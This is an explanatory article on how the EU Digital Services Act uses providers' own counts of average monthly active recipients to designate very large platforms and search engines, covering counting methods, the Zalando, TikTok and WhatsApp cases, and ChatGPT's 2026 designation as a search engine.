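# Counting users to decide who is regulated: the EU's very large platform rule and its use for AI

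## How the EU ties legal duties to the number of users

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or spread information supplied by other people. They include internet access providers, web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Every intermediary has some duties, but the heaviest apply only to services with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, and only after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated them as very large. The company itself usually supplies the user figure behind that decision.

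On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied the rule to an AI chatbot for the first time, designating ChatGPT on the basis of the 159.1 million users that its maker, OpenAI, had declared. The designation raises the question of whether companies' own user counts can also be used to decide which AI systems, more generally, carry heavier duties. The answer depends largely on the details of the existing procedure, which the EU's legislators wrote with social networks, shops and search engines in mind.

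### Why a law would sort services by size

The DSA sets obligations in tiers, since rules light enough for a hobby forum would be too light for YouTube. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) calls this design "asymmetric". All intermediaries have basic obligations, services that host content have more, online platforms and marketplaces have more again, and very large services have an enhanced set.

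The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. According to recital 76, very large services can cause societal risks that differ "in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones, so their providers should meet the highest standard of care. Recital 79 adds that such services strongly influence safety online, public opinion and trade. On enforcement, recital 137 states that when such a service fails in its duties, the failure may affect people in several countries at once and be unusually hard to identify.

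All of this depends on the size of the audience, not on how a particular company behaves. Wikipedia is on the list of very large services along with Temu and Pornhub, while a vicious forum with two million users could not be. Litigants and scholars dispute whether audience size is a good stand-in for danger. The threshold of 45 million users is also partly a convention. It is about a tenth of the EU's population, which recital 76 treats as a "significant reach", but the recital contains no argument that risks change character at that point rather than at 30 or 60 million.

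### Which services the rule can reach

The threshold of 45 million users applies to two legal categories of service, online platforms and online search engines. Under Article 3 of the DSA, an online platform is a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and also disseminates it to the public. An online search engine lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites. A platform that the Commission designates is called a very large online platform (VLOP), and a designated search engine is called a very large online search engine (VLOSE). A service that fits neither definition cannot be designated, however many people use it.

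The platform definition excludes minor features. A newspaper's comments section disseminates what readers write, but it is ancillary to the news, so it does not make the newspaper a platform. The definition also excludes cloud and web-hosting companies when they only supply the infrastructure for somebody else's website or app. These exclusions matter for AI because many AI products combine functions inside the two categories with functions outside them.

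### From a company's count to a designation

The provider, the company that runs the service, first counts its active recipients in the EU each month. These are the people and businesses that used the service that month, whether or not they have an account. The provider then averages the monthly totals over the past six months to get its average monthly active recipients, or AMAR. A service with 60 million active recipients in one month and 40 million in each of the other five has an AMAR of about 43 million, so the one exceptional month does not take it over the 45 million threshold.

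The provider counts its users with its own data and, to a large extent, its own method. Article 33(3) allows the Commission to set a common method through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers the main law gives it. The Commission had not used that power when the legal scholar Garot examined the question in 2026 in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*.

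Under Article 24(2), providers of platforms and search engines had to post their first user figure by 17 February 2023 and must post a new one at least every six months, in a public section of their website or app. The Commission restated the duty in its guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Each service gets its own figure, so Google has separate entries for Search, Play, Maps, Shopping and YouTube. A company with five services of 40 million users each would therefore have no very large service.

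Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator to supervise the DSA there. The most important coordinator for a company is the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment or its legal representative. For 17 of the 28 services now designated, that country is Ireland. The coordinator or the Commission can ask a provider for an up-to-date user figure between publications and can demand an explanation of the calculation and the data behind it, although the answer may not include personal data. A coordinator that has reason to think a service has reached 45 million users must tell the Commission. Recital 78 envisages more frequent reporting for services that are growing very fast, and lists high turnover or market capitalisation as a possible sign that a service could grow quickly.

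The Commission then compares the figure with the threshold. It has little discretion, because under Article 33(4) it "shall" designate a platform or search engine with an AMAR of 45 million or more, after consulting the member state concerned or taking account of what the coordinator has reported. It makes no separate finding that the service is dangerous. It may rely on the published figure, information it has requested, or any other information available. If it relies on anything beyond the published figure, the provider has 10 working days to comment. The Commission can still designate a service if the provider fails to publish a figure or answer a request for information.

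A service that passes the user threshold takes on the extra duties only after the European Commission designates it, which can happen much later. ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The firm attributes the uncertainty about ChatGPT's status in the meantime to a debate over whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine.

The Commission notifies the provider of its decision, and the duties start four months later. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, announced on 31 August 2026, gives the deadline for the three services as January 2027. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) gives it as the end of December 2026, four months after the announcement.

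The process can move quickly by the standards of EU regulation. Temu, an online marketplace, opened in the EU in April 2023, after the DSA had become law, and the Commission designated it on 31 May 2024. The heavier duties applied after a four-month grace period, about 17 months after launch.

### How the threshold moves and how a designation ends

Article 33(2) ties the threshold of 45 million users, roughly a tenth of the EU's population, to changes in that population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the European Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. Later changes are measured from the population at the most recent adjustment. A 5% change is about 22 million people. The Commission's 2025 report put the increase so far at 2.7 million, so the threshold has not changed. Because the adjustment depends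 only on population, a general rise in the number of people using online services would bring more services over the threshold without changing it.

Leaving the top tier takes longer than entering it. A single published six-month average is enough for designation, but the Commission ends a designation only when the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The duties then lapse four months after the Commission notifies the provider. This delay stops services from moving in and out of the tier with each report, but it also leaves some under heavy duties after their audience has shrunk. Only Stripchat, a live-streaming site for adult content, has left so far. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025.

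### What designation brings

Articles 34 to 43 of the DSA contain the additional duties. The main ones are these:

- The provider must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and again before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment covers the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.
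- It must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, for instance by changing the design of the service, its content moderation or its recommendation algorithms.
- It must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.
- It must give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give vetted researchers access to data for the study of systemic risks.
- If it carries advertising, it must keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements, including who paid for them, until a year after each one last appeared.
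- It must pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

A provider must also have a compliance department independent of its operations, and offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. Its regular transparency reports must break the user count down by member state.

The count still matters after designation because the supervisory fee is proportionate to it. Garot distinguishes three uses of the AMAR in the DSA, as public information, as the trigger for designation, and as a basis for dividing the cost of supervision. Designation depends only on which side of 45 million a service is on, so the difference between 80 million and 160 million matters for the fee but not for designation.

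The Commission can enforce these obligations with fines. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it fined three designated services under the DSA: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and the marketplace AliExpress (€550 million).

### The services on the list

The European Commission designated its first 19 services in April 2023, based on the user figures their providers had published. By November 2025 it had made 25 designations and ended one. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 and ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August, which brought the total in force to 28. Its list, last updated on 6 November 2026, still shows 25 platforms and three search engines (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT).

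The declared figures on the Commission's list run from 45 million users for the adult site XNXX to 416.6 million for YouTube. The accuracy of the count matters most for services near the threshold. YouTube could have overstated its audience by half and would still qualify as very large, but Roblox declared 46.6 million, so an overstatement of 4% would be enough to put it below the threshold. The Commission notes on the list that the figures are generally the providers' own and that publishing them does not mean it accepts the counting method.

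In its 2025 report, the European Commission judged the threshold "well calibrated" to catch services that may cause systemic harm. It cited the variety of services it had designated and how quickly it had added Temu and the fashion marketplace Shein. This is some evidence that the procedure works, but it does not show whether services just below 45 million users cause less harm than those just above, and the Commission was assessing a system that it runs. The Commission also accepted that AI systems could fall within the definitions of platform or search engine, and said it might need to revisit its favourable view of those definitions in the next evaluation of the DSA, due by 17 November 2027.

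### The terms needed for AI

An AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that produces text, images, computer code or other output in response to an input. The model provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available. A deployer is a business that uses another company's model in its own product or work. Deployers commonly access the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another and receive the results.

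OpenAI provides both a service, ChatGPT, and the models behind it, which other businesses can use through its API. If a bank builds its customer helpdesk on one of those models, the bank's customers may read the model's output every week without ever opening ChatGPT. Under Articles 24 and 33, only people who use a service count towards its total, so those customers do not add to ChatGPT's figure. Extending the method to AI therefore raises a problem of measurement as well as trust, because even an honest count of a product's users might miss many of the people the company's model reaches.

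## Counting active recipients, step by step

A company calculating its user figure has to decide who counts as active, and remove duplicates and bots as far as it lawfully can, before it averages the monthly totals. Article 3 of the DSA defines an active recipient in two short paragraphs, and recital 77 explains them at more length. The Commission's guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, adds detail but is not binding. The Commission published it on 1 February 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2023, *European Commission provides non-binding guidance*), 16 days before the first deadline.

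The General Court, the EU court where companies first challenge Commission decisions, has since settled some of what the guidance left open. In September 2025 it ruled against Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer that had contested its designation. The judgment, *Zalando v Commission* (case T-348/23), is the main court interpretation of "active" so far. Zalando has appealed.

### Deciding who is active

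Recital 2 lists both business users and consumers as recipients, so a shoe shop that sells through a marketplace can count as a recipient, and so can its customers.

Under Article 3(p), a recipient of an online platform becomes active either by "requesting the online platform to host information" or by "being exposed to information hosted by the online platform" and shown through its interface. Both the person who posts a video and everyone who watches it are therefore active. Under recital 77, viewing or listening is enough, without clicking, commenting, sharing or buying. Ten Thije and van Hoboken pointed out in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, before the first deadline, that this makes the figure closer to a site's unique visitors than to its registered users.

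Under the guidance, a marketplace counts shoppers who look at listings, traders who ask the site to store their offers, and businesses that advertise there. The General Court also interpreted exposure broadly in *Zalando*. According to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a shopper is exposed to a seller's information even by taking note of a product's name, manufacturer, description or photograph.

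The definition for search engines is narrower. Under Article 3(q), an active recipient is someone who has "submitted a query" and then "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface", so opening the home page is not enough. Owners of indexed websites do not count either, because recital 77 does not treat them as actively engaging with the service. ChatGPT is a designated search engine, so this definition applies to it.

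Both definitions leave some cases unclear, and ten Thije and van Hoboken identified several of them early. One is autocomplete, the list of suggestions that appears while a person is still typing. People think of themselves as submitting a query when they press enter, but each keystroke already sends data to the search engine, which returns suggestions drawn from its index. The guidance leans towards counting people only once they press enter, since it covers only those who "actively submit a query", but it does not mention autocomplete. Whether autocomplete counts hardly matters for Google, which is far above the threshold either way, but it could matter for a small search engine whose suggestions appear in a popular browser's address bar.

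It is harder to decide whether to count people who see embedded content, such as a YouTube video or a post from X that appears in a newspaper article with working buttons. The DSA defines an online interface as "any software, including a website or a part thereof", which seems to cover the embedded video, so YouTube would have to count the newspaper's readers. But recital 77 excludes "incidental use" by people who come across a platform's content on another intermediary's service through a link. It is unclear whether embedding is a kind of linking, and the guidance does not address this. In practice, X has counted only people on its own website and app.

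Companies might also split their products to keep each count low. Ten Thije and van Hoboken worried that a social network could present its advertising system or its comments as separate services, each too small to designate. The guidance makes this harder for advertising by telling platforms to count advertisers as recipients of the platform itself.

### Including people who leave few traces

A team that starts from its list of customers or accounts will count too few people. Garot quotes paragraph 95 of *Zalando*, where the General Court held that a provider cannot leave out people who saw hosted information just because they have no account, bought nothing, were inactive for a time, refused cookies or came through an app. The guidance also counts a shopper who scrolls past search results without clicking any.

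These people can make up a large share of the audience. According to *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026), LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. One person can make many visits, so adding the two figures would not give a number of people. But the logged-in figure alone is only 0.2 million above the threshold, and LinkedIn's true total must be higher unless every logged-out visitor also logged in at some point.

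A provider may still ignore visits too short for anyone to have seen anything. Garot reports that the Court accepted minimum visit times of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the type of service and how people use it. The Court also let platforms exclude accidental visits that did not lead to actual exposure. This is more generous to providers than ten Thije and van Hoboken had expected, since they thought someone who opened a product page and left immediately would count.

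The range gives a provider near the threshold considerable freedom. Three seconds is long enough to look at a photograph, while a 45-second minimum would exclude many people who read a short post. Two similar services could therefore choose different minimums and report quite different audiences. The main limit is a general duty. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the Court left each provider responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate the number of recipients. A provider whose minimum put it just below 45 million would therefore need a good reason for choosing that minimum.

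The Court went further than the Commission on accidental visits. The Commission's guidance includes a question about whether to count people who click on a link by mistake, but the answer covers only people who see a platform's content indirectly on another service. For example, someone who reads a line from a Reddit post in Google's search results is using Google, so Reddit need not count them unless they click through. The answer does not cover someone who clicks through, realises the mistake and leaves.

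The person must also be in the EU. Ten Thije and van Hoboken take this to mean that the person is in the EU when they use the service, but the DSA does not specify how a provider should determine where they are. A visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and language settings can point to different countries. A VPN, which routes a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, can add someone to the count or remove them from it. X uses the IP address at the moment of access, to match its practice under data protection law.

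### Removing duplicates without tracking people

Many people use the same service on a phone, a laptop and a work computer. Under Recital 77, providers should avoid counting these people more than once where possible, including when they use different apps, web addresses or domain names. For example, Google Search's total should include a person only once if they use both google.fr and google.de in the same month.

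Matching people with accounts across devices is fairly simple, because the account name is the same on every device. People who stay logged out are much harder to match. A website usually recognises a returning visitor through a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. The cookie does not carry over to another device, and someone who refuses or deletes cookies may look like a new visitor each time they return. Since *Zalando*, providers have to count people who refuse cookies, whose duplicates are the hardest to find.

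Companies could find more of those duplicates by tracking people across devices, but under the guidance they can't do this to comply with the DSA. The duty to count recipients "does not require nor permit" profiling or tracking to avoid double counting, and the DSA provides no legal ground for processing personal data for that purpose. A company therefore has to remove duplicates with whatever it can already lawfully use.

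Ten Thije and van Hoboken showed that if everybody used a service on two devices and the provider counted each device as a person, about 22.5 million people would be enough to reach the 45 million threshold. Counting work computers, tablets and smartwatches too would lower that number further. They concluded that the rule gives companies a reason to track their visitors more closely, since better tracking would lower the count and might postpone designation.

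The guidance came out after they wrote. It removes any argument that the DSA authorises such tracking, but the incentive remains. It also leaves open whether a company may reuse identifiers it already holds for another purpose, such as security or advertising. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors, among other subjects, but have no section on counting recipients.

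The figure therefore depends partly on how a service handles logins. A service that makes everybody log in can remove most duplicates, so it will tend to report a lower number than a service with the same audience that lets people read without an account and collects little data about them. This is awkward because the law also aims to protect privacy.

X's *AMARS in the EU*, the social network's first report under the rule, shows how uncertain a count can be. X stated that a person with several accounts or devices should count only once, but it added 59.8 million logged-in users to 41.1 million logged-out guests to get 100.9 million. That total counts a person twice if they use the app on a phone while logged in and later open a link to a post on a work computer while logged out.

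X had 59.8 million active recipients if every guest was also a logged-in user, and 100.9 million if none was. The true number lies between the two, assuming X counted each group correctly. X was above the 45 million threshold either way, so the overlap did not affect its designation. For a service half its size, however, the range would be 29.9 million to about 50.5 million, and the service would fall below the threshold if slightly more than a quarter of its guests were also logged-in users.

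### Removing bots

Automated programs, or bots, also visit websites. Some post messages, while others, known as scrapers, copy pages in bulk. Recital 77 allows but does not require providers to exclude bots from the count if they can do so "without further processing of personal data and tracking". The guidance likewise allows providers to exclude bots if they have the technical means to identify them.

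To discount bots, a provider has to recognise them. Ten Thije and van Hoboken mention visits that last a fraction of a second and traffic from particular sources as possible signs. A minimum visit time therefore removes some bots, along with people who left at once, without anybody having to identify the visitor. It will miss a bot that stays on the page as long as a person would.

X instead reused parts of its method for counting monetizable daily active users, an existing measure of the people it can show advertisements to, for its DSA figure. Its staff reviewed a random sample to identify bots and scrapers. With a sample, the company doesn't have to examine every visitor, but the result depends on how well the reviewers can tell a bot from a person. In principle, a company could estimate duplicates in the same way, by finding out how many devices a sample of consenting users have and applying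 a correction to the rest. Neither recital 77 nor the guidance mentions this method, so the company would have to defend its estimate as reliable.

Ten Thije and van Hoboken note that user numbers can affect what a platform is worth, because advertisers want to reach people rather than bots. A company might therefore prefer to report a large audience to its investors and a smaller one to its regulator. X explained that its DSA count includes groups that its advertising measure leaves out, mainly people without accounts.

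### Averaging the monthly counts

Once the team has a total for each month, the calculation is simple:

AMAR = (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄ + M₅ + M₆) ÷ 6

Here M₁ to M₆ are the six monthly totals. If a marketplace counts 41, 43, 44, 46, 48 and 50 million, the total is 272 million and the average is 45.3 million, which is over the threshold.

Now suppose that 3% of each month's recipients are people the marketplace had already counted on another device. Without these duplicates, the average falls to 44.0 million, which is under the threshold. Even a 1% correction would have been enough. Whether this company faces annual audits and risk assessments therefore depends on how well it removes duplicates.

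The correction would keep this marketplace out of the top tier only temporarily, because its audience is growing. If the audience stayed at 50 million for the next six months, the average would be 48.5 million after removing the same 3%. But a service with a stable audience of 45.3 million could stay out of the top tier indefinitely by making the same correction.

The team should remove duplicates within each month, not across the six months. Someone who visits every month is counted six times and so adds one to the average, while someone who visits in only one month adds one sixth. The guidance is confusing on this point because it describes the figure as reflecting everybody who engaged "at least once in the previous six month period". Recital 77 uses the vaguer phrase "at least once in a given period of time".

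The two readings can give very different results. Suppose 60 million different people use a travel site over six months, each of them in two of those months. The site's monthly average is 20 million. If it counted everyone who visited at least once in the six months, it would report 60 million and cross the threshold. Article 24(2) requires average *monthly* recipients, so the lower figure is almost certainly the right one, and the guidance's phrase is probably loosely drafted.

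Companies do not always keep to the six months either. X labelled its first figure an estimate based on the last 45 days. An election or a major sports tournament would affect a 45-day figure more than a six-month average, because it could fill much of the shorter period.

As Garot recounts, the General Court accepted in paragraph 98 that the broad definition might lead some providers to overestimate their audience. It saw no problem for designation, which depends on a threshold and not an exact number. But underestimates would defeat the aims of the DSA, because a service that should have the heavier duties could escape them.

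This reasoning works well for YouTube or X, where a few million extra users change nothing. It is less convincing for the marketplace in the example, which has 44.0 million real recipients but a count of 45.3 million, and would take on the heavier duties only because it had failed to remove duplicates. The Court's preference is still defensible if one thinks missing a very large service is worse than over-regulating one that is nearly as large. But the company then takes on heavier duties because of an uncertainty that the law partly creates by limiting the data that could resolve it.

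### Publishing the figure

A provider that publishes its figure does not have to send it to the Commission unless asked, although the guidance encourages it to do so and to explain its method. The Commission avoided saying plainly whether providers must publish an actual number. It posed that question in the guidance, then replied that they must publish "information on the average monthly active recipients", which repeats the wording of Article 24(2).

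Companies have interpreted this in different ways. Chess.com's *Compliance With The European Union Digital Services Act* (2026) and SAP's *Monthly Active Recipients According to the DSA*, from the software company's community site, give unrounded figures. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* (2024) gives a rounded number. Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* (2026) gives only an upper limit for the smaller services, and the stock photo site Pexels (2026) states only that it is below the threshold.

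| Provider | Published figure | Period | Explanation of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100.9 million, split into logged-in users and guests | Last 45 days | Who counts, treatment of bots, location by IP address |
| Chess.com | 9,475,241 | Six months, reported on 2 January 2026 | Brief: includes people without accounts and averages the months |
| SAP | 221,338 | Past six months, without dates | None |
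| Airbnb | About 33.5 million | August 2023 to January 2024 | A reference to recital 77 |
| Apple | Under 1 million each for Apple Books and Podcasts Subscriptions | Six months to 31 December 2025 | Approximation from information readily available to the company |
| Pexels | Below 45 million | January to June 2026 | None |

An exact figure is not necessarily more accurate. If Chess.com had missed duplicates equal to 1% of its total, its figure would be wrong by about 95,000 people, so the last four digits mean little. Apple's upper limits are less precise but probably sufficient, since it doesn't matter whether a bookshop with under a million users has 400,000 or 700,000. Rijo reports that Apple's August 2026 filing gives a figure of 153 million for the App Store, which is already a designated service.

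The answer from Pexels is less useful. It indicates that the Commission need not designate the site, but it doesn't show whether the audience is 4 million or 44 million, or whether it is growing. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge whether Pexels might be among the next services to cross the threshold.

Even where companies publish full numbers, comparing them is risky because figures from different providers are not necessarily like for like, as A&L Goodbody warns. When the Commission set the supervisory fees for 2023, it used its own estimates, citing differences in providers' methods, data sources and precision. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court agreed that the Commission had valid reasons to doubt whether the providers' methods were consistent.

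Zalando argued that such differences made the whole system unfair, and that the definition was too vague to be lawful. The Court rejected both arguments. According to A&L Goodbody's account of the ruling, if other companies count badly, they are failing to follow the DSA, and this is not a defect in the DSA. Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025) reports that the judges also reasoned that a concept covering everything from social networks to online shops will involve some uncertainty.

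A common method would remove some of this uncertainty. According to Garot, who credits the legal scholar Martin Husovec, the original proposal for the DSA would have required the Commission to adopt one, but the final text made this optional. At the *TikTok* hearing, the Commission argued that setting out a very detailed method in a delegated act would be counterproductive, because it might have to update the method every year. The Court was not persuaded, and pointed out that recital 77 cites changes in markets and technology as a reason for giving the Commission the power to adopt such acts.

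The *TikTok* judgment concerned fees, but the Court also held that AMAR must have the same meaning throughout the DSA. It required the Commission to adopt a delegated act setting out its method for calculating AMAR before fixing the fee again. Garot infers that publication, designation and fees will now all have to use the same method. The Commission has up to 12 months to comply once the judgment becomes final, but it has appealed, so that period does not begin while the appeal is pending.

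Zalando filed its own appeal on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). The company was set to argue that the ruling rests on a "severely flawed definition" for counting users, Brandstätter (2025) reported for the news service MLex. In August, Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the lack of a clear counting method could decide whether smaller services and services that are only partly platforms cross the 45 million threshold.

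## Services only partly covered: Zalando, WhatsApp and ChatGPT

To count its users, a provider must know which service it is counting. For some companies that is the hardest part, because the DSA's definitions clearly cover only some of what their product does. Zalando sells its own clothes alongside those of other companies. WhatsApp carries both private messages and public announcements. ChatGPT searches the web for some answers and writes others from what its model learned in training.

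The provider of such a hybrid service must decide which part of the product is a platform or search engine, and then work out which people used that part. That group can be far smaller than the product's total audience. Zalando had about 83 million monthly visitors when the Commission designated it, but argued that only about 30 million of them counted.

### Zalando: two businesses on one website

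Zalando sells some goods directly through a business it calls Zalando Retail. In its Partner Programme, outside sellers offer their own goods on the same website. In early 2023 Zalando reported that around 83.3 million people used the site each month, according to Courthouse News, and the Commission based Zalando's designation on that total.

A platform stores and publishes information that its users supply. A shoe brand that sends Zalando photographs and descriptions counts as a user, so the General Court held that the Partner Programme is a platform. Zalando Retail publishes only Zalando's own information, so it is not a platform. Zalando's user count under the rule therefore depended on how many of the 83 million visitors had seen a partner's offers.

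According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Zalando put that number at about 30 million, based on the value of partner sales. Zalando probably multiplied its 83.3 million visitors by roughly the partners' share of sales. On its corporate website, it states that its retail business makes more than 60% of its sales, which leaves less than 40% for partners. A partner share of 37% would give about 31 million.

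Sales are a poor measure of what people saw. A shopper who looks through twenty partner dresses and then buys only a pair of Zalando's own socks adds nothing to partner sales. Sales could also overstate how many people saw partner offers, if partners earned most of their money from a few expensive coats that hardly anyone looked at. A&L Goodbody explains that the General Court rejected the sales-based method because a person can be exposed to an offer without buying anything.

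To make a better estimate, Zalando would have needed to know which visitors had seen a partner's offer, but the shop's layout made that difficult. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they sometimes shared a single product page. Customers found out who the seller was only after choosing an option such as a size. If someone left the page before then, Zalando could not assign the visit to itself or the partner.

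The Court held that, because Zalando could not separate the two groups, the Commission could treat all 83 million visitors as exposed to partner offers. This presumption probably overstated the number, since some people must have followed a link to one of Zalando's own products and left. But Zalando designs the website and holds the records, so it is much better placed than the Commission to find out how many did. If missing records lowered the count, companies would have a reason not to keep them. Under the ruling, Zalando can still reduce its figure if it finds a reliable way to count only the people exposed to partner content.

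Zalando objects that the Commission is being inconsistent. If customers can't tell Zalando's content from its partners', the company argues, then all of it should count as Zalando's own, and the DSA should not apply at all. Zalando also checks its partners' images and descriptions and sometimes changes them, and it relies on older case law under which a company that takes an active role in other people's content is not acting as an intermediary.

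The Court answered that the information still comes at least partly from the sellers, even after Zalando has edited it. This seems a correct reading of the definition, which depends on who supplied the information. Customers' confusion about the seller makes the audience harder to count but doesn't change who supplied the photographs.

The dispute over numbers has continued since the designation. The European Commission now lists two figures for Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. Adding them would double-count anyone who saw both kinds of content. The second figure is close to the 27 million that Zalando gives on its website and well below the 45-million threshold. The Commission must end a designation after a full year below that threshold, so accepting Zalando's narrower count could release the company from the heavier duties.

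Zalando's appeal, case C-724/25 P, raises six grounds, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Zalando argues that it is not an online platform, and that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The other three grounds concern the hosting rules, the company's rights of defence and legal certainty. The Court of Justice will consider only points of law, so it will not recount the visitors. The case was still pending when Garot reviewed it at the end of July 2026.

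The argument about the burden of proof matters most for other hybrid services. If Zalando wins on it, the Commission may need evidence of how many people saw the regulated part of a product, most of which will be in the company's own records. If Zalando loses, companies will have a reason to keep the parts of their products separate, or at least to record who uses each part. Amazon is also a hybrid service, selling its own goods beside those of outside sellers, but the General Court upheld its designation in November 2025.

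### WhatsApp: counting a single feature

The European Commission designated WhatsApp on 26 January 2026 because of one feature, Channels, which lets people and organisations send updates to a broad audience. In its announcement, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), the Commission called WhatsApp a hybrid of private messaging and an online platform. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by the news site PYMNTS.

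The Commission left private messages out, as Lacourt (2026) also notes in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*. By definition, a platform must disseminate information to the public, which Recital 14 explains as making it available to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". A football club that posts to its channel doesn't choose who will receive the post, unlike someone who writes to a family group.

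WhatsApp could therefore be designated on a much narrower count than Zalando. Channels is a distinct feature, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can record who opens it and does not have to count people who only send messages to friends. But WhatsApp has shown channels in the same tab as friends' status updates, so someone who opens the tab to see a friend's photos may scroll past a channel's post. Whether Meta counts such people could matter, because the figure would fall below the threshold if 13% of the people in it should not have been counted.

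According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission likewise designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service.

### ChatGPT's figures and the wait for a decision

OpenAI does not publish an EU figure for ChatGPT as a whole under the DSA. Its help page, OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives a figure for "ChatGPT search", meaning the product's online search features. The company has reported the following averages:

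| Six months ending | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Change from the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | +269% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | +192% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | +32% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | +17% |

The latest figure is more than four times the threshold and equals about two-fifths of the EU's population. OpenAI launched the search feature at the end of October 2024, first for paying users, and later opened it to everyone. The first figure must therefore mostly count people who reached the web through ChatGPT in earlier ways. Some of the later growth came from people who already used the chatbot and gained access to search, so these figures do not measure the growth of ChatGPT's audience.

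ChatGPT can also search the web without the user requesting it. OpenAI could raise or lower the count by changing how readily ChatGPT searches, even if the same people kept asking the same questions. Google has no comparable control over its figure, because everyone who uses Google Search runs searches.

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and the Commission confirmed that it was assessing the number. According to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, the main question was whether to treat the search function as a separate service or as part of ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *European Commission Reviews Whether ChatGPT Falls Under EU Digital Services Act Rules* (2026) reported that the Commission was still examining the classification in April 2026. On 30 July, Stan (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform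 rules* that the designation could come as soon as August.

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, ten months after OpenAI first published a user figure above the threshold of 45 million. The heavier duties begin around the turn of 2027, more than fourteen months after OpenAI published that figure. The Commission needed the time to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. Counting users had little to do with the delay, since the figure was already more than two and a half times the threshold.

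There is no public sign of a court challenge by OpenAI. A company normally has two months and ten days from notification to bring one, so the deadline probably passed around 10 November. A challenge filed near the deadline might still become public, because court cases take time to appear in the EU's Official Journal, as Zalando's appeal did after two months.

### Whether a chatbot that writes answers is a search engine

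Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", with results "in any format". The definition predates ChatGPT, but it does not require results to be a list of links.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT easily fits the definition when it searches the web. It turns a user's prompt into a search, then returns a summary with links to the websites it found. People can set it as their browser's default search engine, and publishers can control whether their sites appear in its results with the same kind of tags they use for Google. Google and Bing now also place AI-written summaries among their results. If writing an answer took a service outside the definition, Google Search would gradually stop qualifying as its summaries replaced links.

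ChatGPT does not search every website, since some publishers block it. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" allow for such gaps. They note that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and that nobody doubts it is a search engine.

They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the recital, an online search engine could be provided through a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer from several sources. This is the best evidence that the EU's legislators wanted the definition to reach chatbots, although it comes from a different law and, as a recital, is not binding. It also applies only "to the extent that" the chatbot performs searches, which supports covering ChatGPT's search function more than its other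 functions.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a broader case, based on function and risk. It notes that the Commission looked at substance rather than formal labels when it decided who was the "provider" of X, and it recommends the same approach to search engines. It also warns that chatbots keep readers away from the publishers whose work they summarise. These are reasons to regulate ChatGPT, but they don't show that it meets the definition. Many risky services are neither platforms nor search engines, and the Commission cannot designate them.

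The most serious objection is that a chatbot may not be an intermediary. The DSA divides intermediary services into transmission, temporary storage (caching) and hosting. It also calls search engines intermediary services, but doesn't assign them to any of these three kinds. Lorente and Gardhouse discuss a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that large generative models cannot be hosting services because the model, not the user, produces the text. The argument draws on a ruling that a company can lose its status as a host by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the content is much further from neutral than one that promotes what its users wrote.

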